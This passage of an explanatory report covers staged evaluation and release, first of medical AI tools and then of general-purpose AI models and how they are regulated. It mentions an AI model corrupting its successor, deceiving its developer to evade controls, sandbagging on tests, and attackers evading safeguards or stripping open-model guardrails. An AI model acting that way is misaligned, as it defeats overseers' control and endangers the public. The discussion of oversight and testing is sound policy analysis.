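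The doctors rated visits from the written notes, without seeing the patients, and AI Consult encourages clinicians to write longer notes. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the records rather than the care. Two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it.

Patients' own reports were inconclusive. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda had no answer from about 60% of patients.

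In the silent half of the rollout, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit with a clinician who could not see AI Consult's red warnings. Reviewers thought that following the warnings might have prevented the lapse in care. An infant also died in the group with the tool, early in the rollout, when red warnings did not always appear. A silent trial of a tool that may detect emergencies needs a rule for when someone should tell the clinician about a hidden warning, even though neither case proves that a visible warning would have saved a life.

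### What the randomised trial found

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a later trial, from April to July 2025, to measure patient outcomes (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

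After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult, while at another only 90 of 675 did, so the raw totals partly compare one neighbourhood's patients with another's. The adjusted result was still uncertain, with a range from 45% lower odds to 8% higher.

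Expert reviewers again rated diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool. They also examined 1,000 of its red warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. No serious harm was linked to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Showing a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.8% would take about 73,000 patients in each group, even before allowing for the similarity of patients who share a clinician. Agweyu and colleagues had an estimate that more than 100,000 patients might be needed to detect modest differences in rare outcomes, and the organisations involved decided not to extend the trial. For Penda, continuing to use the tool is defensible because it costs about four US cents per patient and seems to improve decisions. However, there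 is not yet proof that a health ministry would improve patients' health by paying for it.

### Switching clinics over in random order

MASAI and Penda both compared people who had the tool with people who did not over the same period. A health service that intends to give a tool to everyone can use a *stepped-wedge trial* instead. All the clinics start without the tool, and a randomly chosen group switches over at each step until every clinic has it.

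Suppose four groups of clinics make errors in 30% of visits. Better training lowers the rate by one percentage point a month everywhere, and the tool lowers it by another five points. Bold figures are for clinics with the tool.

| Month | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | **24%** | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | **23%** | **23%** | 28% | 28% |
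| 3 | **22%** | **22%** | **22%** | 27% |
| 4 | **21%** | **21%** | **21%** | **21%** |

Comparing the first month with the last would make the tool appear to cause a fall of nine points. The bold figures average 22% and the others 29%, but this gap of seven points is still too large because most of the bold figures come from later months. Comparing clinics within the same month gives the right answer of five points. The random order also matters because the best-run clinics might otherwise volunteer to go first.

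This design suits a service that can train only a few clinics at a time, and every clinic eventually gets the tool. It works badly when outcomes take a long time to appear. If each step had to last two years to count interval cancers, four steps would take eight years. The design can also underestimate a tool's benefit if that benefit grows with practice, as AI Consult's did, unless the analysis allows for the time since each clinic switched.

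A stepped-wedge trial needs stopping rules because it will otherwise expose every clinic to the tool, whether or not it works. The health service could delay each step until an independent committee has reviewed the last one, and return clinics to their old methods if serious missed diagnoses exceed a set limit. Such committees usually require very strong evidence of benefit to end a trial early, often a result that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 trials. They do so because early results tend to exaggerate benefits, and stopping loses the chance to find rarer harms. A committee can reasonably act on weaker evidence of harm, as long as it allows for false alarms from repeated checks.

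### Approving updates in advance

The Transpara software used in MASAI had changed by the time the trial reported its final results. In the Norwegian records, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but did no better on interval cancers. Regulators have to decide how much of the evidence for an old version still applies to a new one.

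In the United States, a device maker can ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release the updates it describes without a new application for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their effects. The guidance also explains which changes still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). It is not legally binding.

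A plan for breast-screening software might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the software on images from a new make of scanner |
| Test | Run both versions on the same 1,000 mammograms with cancer, none of them used in training |
| Limit | The new version detects at most 2 percentage points fewer cancers, with 95% confidence |
| Effects to assess | More false alarms, or worse results on older scanners |
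| Outside the plan | Clearing mammograms that no radiologist has read |

Running both versions on the same mammograms makes the test efficient, because only the cases where they disagree affect the comparison. If each version finds 30 cancers that the other misses, the estimated difference is zero and the new version is unlikely to be more than 1.3 percentage points worse, so it passes. MASAI's researchers plan to store their mammograms to test later versions this way.

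The limit should be measured against the version the FDA originally approved. If each update is allowed to be 2 points worse than the one before, five updates could lower detection by 10 points without exceeding the limit. A test on stored images cannot show whether radiologists will respond differently to the new scores, so a hospital should still introduce a large update gradually.

Britain's AI Airlock addresses the earlier problem of deciding what evidence a new kind of product should need. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency launched it in 2024 as a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies, regulators and the health service examine products together. The first group included software that drafts the summary of a radiology report and a system for monitoring other AI tools in hospitals. Taking part is not approval. The Airlock may reveal gaps in the rules before a product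 reaches many patients, but it can examine only a handful of products at a time.

### Is the evidence too thin?

Critics of the American system object that many devices reach patients with little clinical evidence, and that approving changes in advance lets makers modify these devices further on the same weak evidence. Makers get most AI devices onto the US market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, which rarely requires a clinical trial. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu and colleagues examined 130 devices that the FDA had cleared since 2015. For 126 of them, the public summaries reported only tests on past records, and the Epic model shows that such tests can be misleading.

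Device makers reply that a full trial of every update would keep improvements from patients. MASAI took nearly five years from its first participant to its final results, so a trial on that scale for each new version would always test obsolete software. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that across the whole trial, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard screening found 5.0. In a programme that screens a million women a year, each year without the software would mean about 1,400 fewer cancers found at screening, though finding some of those would not have helped the patient.

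That is a good argument against repeating MASAI for every update, but makers should still run some trials. A controlled trial makes most sense for the first version and for any change in the software's role, such as letting it clear mammograms alone. For smaller updates, a screening programme could have its computers randomly assign each new mammogram to the old or the new version, much as computers assigned women to groups in MASAI. With 100,000 women on each version, the programme would almost certainly notice within a year if the new one found a fifth fewer cancers. It would still need to wait about two years to count the interval cancers.

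## Can general-purpose AI models be released in stages?

The breast-screening software in the Swedish trial did one task, and the researchers could count the cancers it missed. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions, and users keep finding uses that nobody tested. Developers can still release these models in stages, but a small stage limits the danger less than it does for a driverless taxi.

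Releasing a general-purpose model to only 10,000 people at first limits the number of users, but not what they ask it to do. A taxi company, by contrast, can keep its first 20 self-driving cars in one district. A model's release can also expand quickly because the developer doesn't have to manufacture anything for each new user. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o went from a small trial to every user in about a day.

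Some users also look for ways around a model's safeguards and share what works, so a low failure rate among friendly early users may not last. The *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, each would have a 6.7% chance of success, and an attacker with 50 attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success.

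New models also pose risks before anyone outside the company has access, because developers use them on their own code and experiments. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, because these arose much earlier in development. It adds that, during internal use, a model with aims its developer did not intend might try to corrupt its successor.

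### From internal use to open weights

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can learn | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff, and AI agents working for them | How it behaves on long, real tasks | Yes |
| Outside testers | Government institutes and specialist firms | Whether experts can draw out dangerous abilities | Yes |
| Vetted users | People or organisations whose identity and purpose the developer has checked | How it performs in skilled work | Yes |
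| Limited features | The public, but without, say, the power to act on websites | Common failures, and how people attack the safeguards | Yes |
| General access | Anyone with an account | Rarer failures and unexpected uses | Yes |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file of numbers that makes up the model | Only what users choose to report | No |

A developer can skip stages or run several at once, and it usually decides for itself when to move on.

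An early example of staged release is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is tiny by today's standards. OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published the smallest of four versions in February, the next two in May and August, and the largest in November. Between releases, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' writing. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the August version's 6.72. OpenAI treated this small difference as a reason to release the largest model, and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

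Each stage informed the next, but two graduate students had already trained and published a full-size copy in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. Holding back a model therefore gains time only until someone else builds an equivalent one.

### Restricted releases in 2026

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was skilled at hacking. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic gave access to large firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. When Anthropic announced the release, over 99% of the flaws were unrepaired.

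Britain's AISI also tested the model, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. The practice network had no active defenders, so the result did not show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

Anthropic wanted better safeguards before it gave the public a model as capable as Mythos Preview, and it tried them first on a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7. This order was sensible because a flaw in the safeguards would do less harm in a weaker model. The plan would have been easier to judge if Anthropic had also stated the highest safeguard failure rate it would accept. Unauthorized users can also gain access to a restricted model. Bloomberg reported that month that a small group had reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems, and Anthropic said it was investigating.

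OpenAI took a broader approach in the same month with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI began with vetted security firms and researchers and planned to admit thousands of individuals who had proved their identity. Checking identities lets a company admit far more defenders than choosing organisations one by one. It deters people who fear being caught, but it cannot establish what a user intends, and criminals can steal a verified account.

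### Why open weights need stronger evidence

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban accounts and switch the model off. If it bans attackers after three attempts, the 6.7% chance of success per attempt gives them only a 19% chance overall, unless they open new accounts. None of this works once people have downloaded the weights, and the developer can't delete their copies.

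Users can also remove the safeguards. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, a Tech Policy Press article, reports that this sometimes takes only minutes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model whose guardrails had been removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. The article does not establish whether the answer would have worked.

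Suppose a fault in a model enables two serious frauds a day. If the developer hosts the model, notices the fault and withdraws the model after ten days, there will be 20 frauds. If the weights are public and people use them for three years, there will be about 2,200. To cause the same expected harm, the open model must have a daily fraud rate about 110 times lower. By the zero-failure bound, showing this takes about 110 times as many tests without a failure.

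Before a developer publishes a model's weights, testers need to examine the model with its safeguards removed and after further training on dangerous material. Testing the ordinary product isn't enough, because anyone with the weights can make the same changes. OpenAI trained copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking before it published the weights in August 2025. The copies performed worse than o3, a model OpenAI already offered, and only slightly better in biology than existing open models. That was relevant evidence, but people may later find better ways to train the same weights, so a developer should leave a safety margin.

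Reviewers can test an open model with its safeguards removed, which answers the objection some people raise that review is pointless because users can remove them. Tech Policy Press also rejects that objection. A better objection is that restrictions have drawbacks. In *Policy Approaches*, a chapter of its 2024 report on open models, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) warned that they could slow research, including safety research, and drive talent to more permissive countries. Holding back a model also protects nobody if it adds nothing to the models already available.

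In 2024 the NTIA recommended that the US government set criteria for which models need testing before their weights become widely available. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly. It proposes several levels of openness, depending on how safe a model has been shown to be. A developer could, for instance, host a model for six months before publishing the weights. This hosting period would reveal common failures, but not what people can do with a modified copy.

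### Assessors inside the companies

The evidence for moving a model to the next stage comes mostly from its developer, which has a financial interest in the move. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and desks. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope.

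Embedded assessors can examine things that testing the model does not cover, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use and how staff respond to alarms. An assessor embedded at Cruise could have watched the full crash video without waiting ten days for the company to hand it over.

The public still sees less than the assessors do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers advance faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers cannot check whether METR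 chose the right one.

OpenAI can also redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. A two-month delay could mean that a finding is published after the decision it was supposed to inform. Both companies' arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold none of its shares, but even they rely on the company for continued access. A law requiring access would reduce the pressure this creates, and so would letting assessors send a complete report to a regulator in confidence.

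### California's law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some disclosure compulsory. *Trust but Verify* (2026) is a review of the law by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Policymakers risk entrenching bad methods if they make rules too early and leaving people unprotected if they wait too long. To address both risks, SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims.

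Anthropic listed the main duties when it endorsed the bill. Developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk before deploying powerful new models. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, give it confidential summaries of the risks of internal use, and protect whistleblowers. They face fines if they break their published commitments.

The law does not set a maximum failure rate or require the state to approve a release. Its definition of a critical incident is also narrow. Stolen weights or a loss of control count if they lead to death or injury. If nobody is hurt, an incident counts mainly when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore not qualify, even though near misses are among the best warnings.

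Carnegie's reviewers consider the law a critical first step, but want California to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents, strengthen independent assessment, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Amos Toh is also particularly concerned about internal use, and argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

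### A waiting period before internal use

Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), Anna Wang proposes that a developer send an auditor a *hash* of a checkpoint, a short fingerprint of its exact weights, and then wait before using that checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

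The rule would apply once a model was substantially more capable than the last model that had completed a waiting period. Training could continue during the wait, because blocking it would give developers a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

A fixed waiting period is easy to verify, but the amount of testing done during it also matters. Suppose a company runs 100 isolated AI agents for 90 days and sees no serious misbehaviour. By the zero-failure bound, the rate could still be as high as one incident per 3,000 agent-days. If the company then put 10,000 agents to work, that rate would mean about three incidents a day. After the waiting period, the company should therefore move to a small internal stage, not to unlimited use.

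Repairs are another difficulty. If testers find a fault on day 80 and the developer fixes it, the new checkpoint has a new hash, so the wait begins again. Restarting the wait is right in principle, but it gives the developer an incentive to call the fault minor.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports a narrower version. In September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower gains in capability, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes a legal "speed limit" that would bar developers, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. Unlike Wang's rule, the limit would not stop staff from using the new model for other work.

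Critics object that this would slow progress very little. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock use one model of AI progress to calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which built that model, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

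The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model during the wait. If the new model would make them 1.2 times as fast, the work they do in a 60-day wait would have taken 50 days with it, so they lose ten days. If it would make them three times as fast, they lose 40. The rule therefore slows a company most when a new model is a large advance, which is when extra testing is most useful.

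In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes the 14-day pledge. He supposes that self-improving AI needs six more generations to become dangerous, so the waits would total 84 days. This is a strong objection to the pledge as a way to slow AI down, but a weaker one to the pledge as a trial of the procedure. Lifland welcomes the pledge partly because it is such a trial.

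### Testing by governments

Microsoft wants the law to require government testing of the most advanced models before release. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), it argues that these models may have new abilities and risks that are less well understood, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. Scrutiny would increase with risk, and governments could go from asking for more information to restricting a developer's computing power.

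A testing requirement is weaker if the tester cannot block a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's comments on a proposed US framework, raises this problem. Under the framework, the government's testing centre could not block a model, and a developer could release its model if the centre missed its deadline. For example, if the centre could properly examine eight models a year and companies submitted 20, they could release 12 without a proper examination.

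But without a deadline, an understaffed agency could hold up useful models indefinitely. A reasonable compromise would let the agency extend the deadline when it gives a specific reason, and use fees from developers to pay for more testers. Amodei wants governments to be able to block both releases and internal use, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he would rather governments make them than companies, which would weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

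In Britain, the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). AISI has the expertise to test models but is not a regulator. It relies on companies' cooperation, which does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The Committee identified ten gaps, including no independent checks on safety claims, no power to halt a deployment, and no adequate safeguards for irreversible releases.

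Its first gap is that it does not define acceptable harm. Without a definition, testers cannot work out how many clean tests are enough. The Committee wants the government to decide which risks society should accept and to answer to Parliament for the decision. However, American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could bar a company from offering a risky service to British customers, but it could not easily stop people from downloading a model published abroad. The Committee therefore also wants an international convention on AI safety.

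### If the first failure is a catastrophe

These stages all work best against frequent, moderate harms. Suppose a developer gives 10,000 people access to a model before opening it to 100 million. The rates below are invented for illustration.

| Harm | Share of users involved | Expected cases among 10,000 | Expected cases among 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that loses someone money | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
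| A serious crime with the model's help | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| An attack that kills thousands | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 | 1 |

The small stage would almost certainly reveal the bad advice. It would have a 90% chance of revealing none of the crimes and would provide no useful evidence about the attack, which has a 63% chance of happening at least once at full scale. Forecasts from the worst queries in a small test could help predict rare harmful answers, but they do not account for people who change their methods. A disaster that begins with an AI agent inside the company may not require outside users.

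One reply is that failed attempts are more common than successful attacks. If 1,000 people try for each one who succeeds, a stage with a million users would include about ten attempts, and investigators could learn from them before the release expands further. This helps against clumsy attackers, but a skilled one might escape notice by splitting the work into harmless-looking questions or using several accounts.

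Another reply is that a restricted stage gives defenders time even if it provides no evidence about catastrophe. Microsoft recommends using the period before a new ability spreads to strengthen the systems it could be used to attack. If a model found 1,000 flaws in important software and defenders repaired 2% of the remaining ones each day, about 750 would be left after 14 days and about 160 after 90 days. The benefit ends when attackers get an equally capable model, and leading open models are only months behind. The extra time also helps less against a biological attack, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

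The most convincing reply is that developers should establish, before the first stage of release, whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. If experts cannot get serious help with a biological weapon from the model, even after removing its safeguards and training it further, the developer can release it in ordinary stages to find lesser harms. If they can, the developer should not treat a small number of users as a safeguard, because one user may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The test has to rule out that the model is deliberately underperforming, which nobody can yet do with certainty.

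A developer can limit what the first agents it uses internally can do. It can apply the same barriers as for a dangerous test and also prevent the agents from changing their own monitoring or their successor's training. Microsoft also proposes a brake, outside the model's control, that can pause or isolate the model. These limits make the model less useful for research, so competition gives companies a reason to relax them early.

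Amodei and Lifland disagree about how far such measures can reduce the risk. Amodei believes the right choices can make it very small, and considers a pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland believes that getting the risk that low would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and seek that agreement during the pause.
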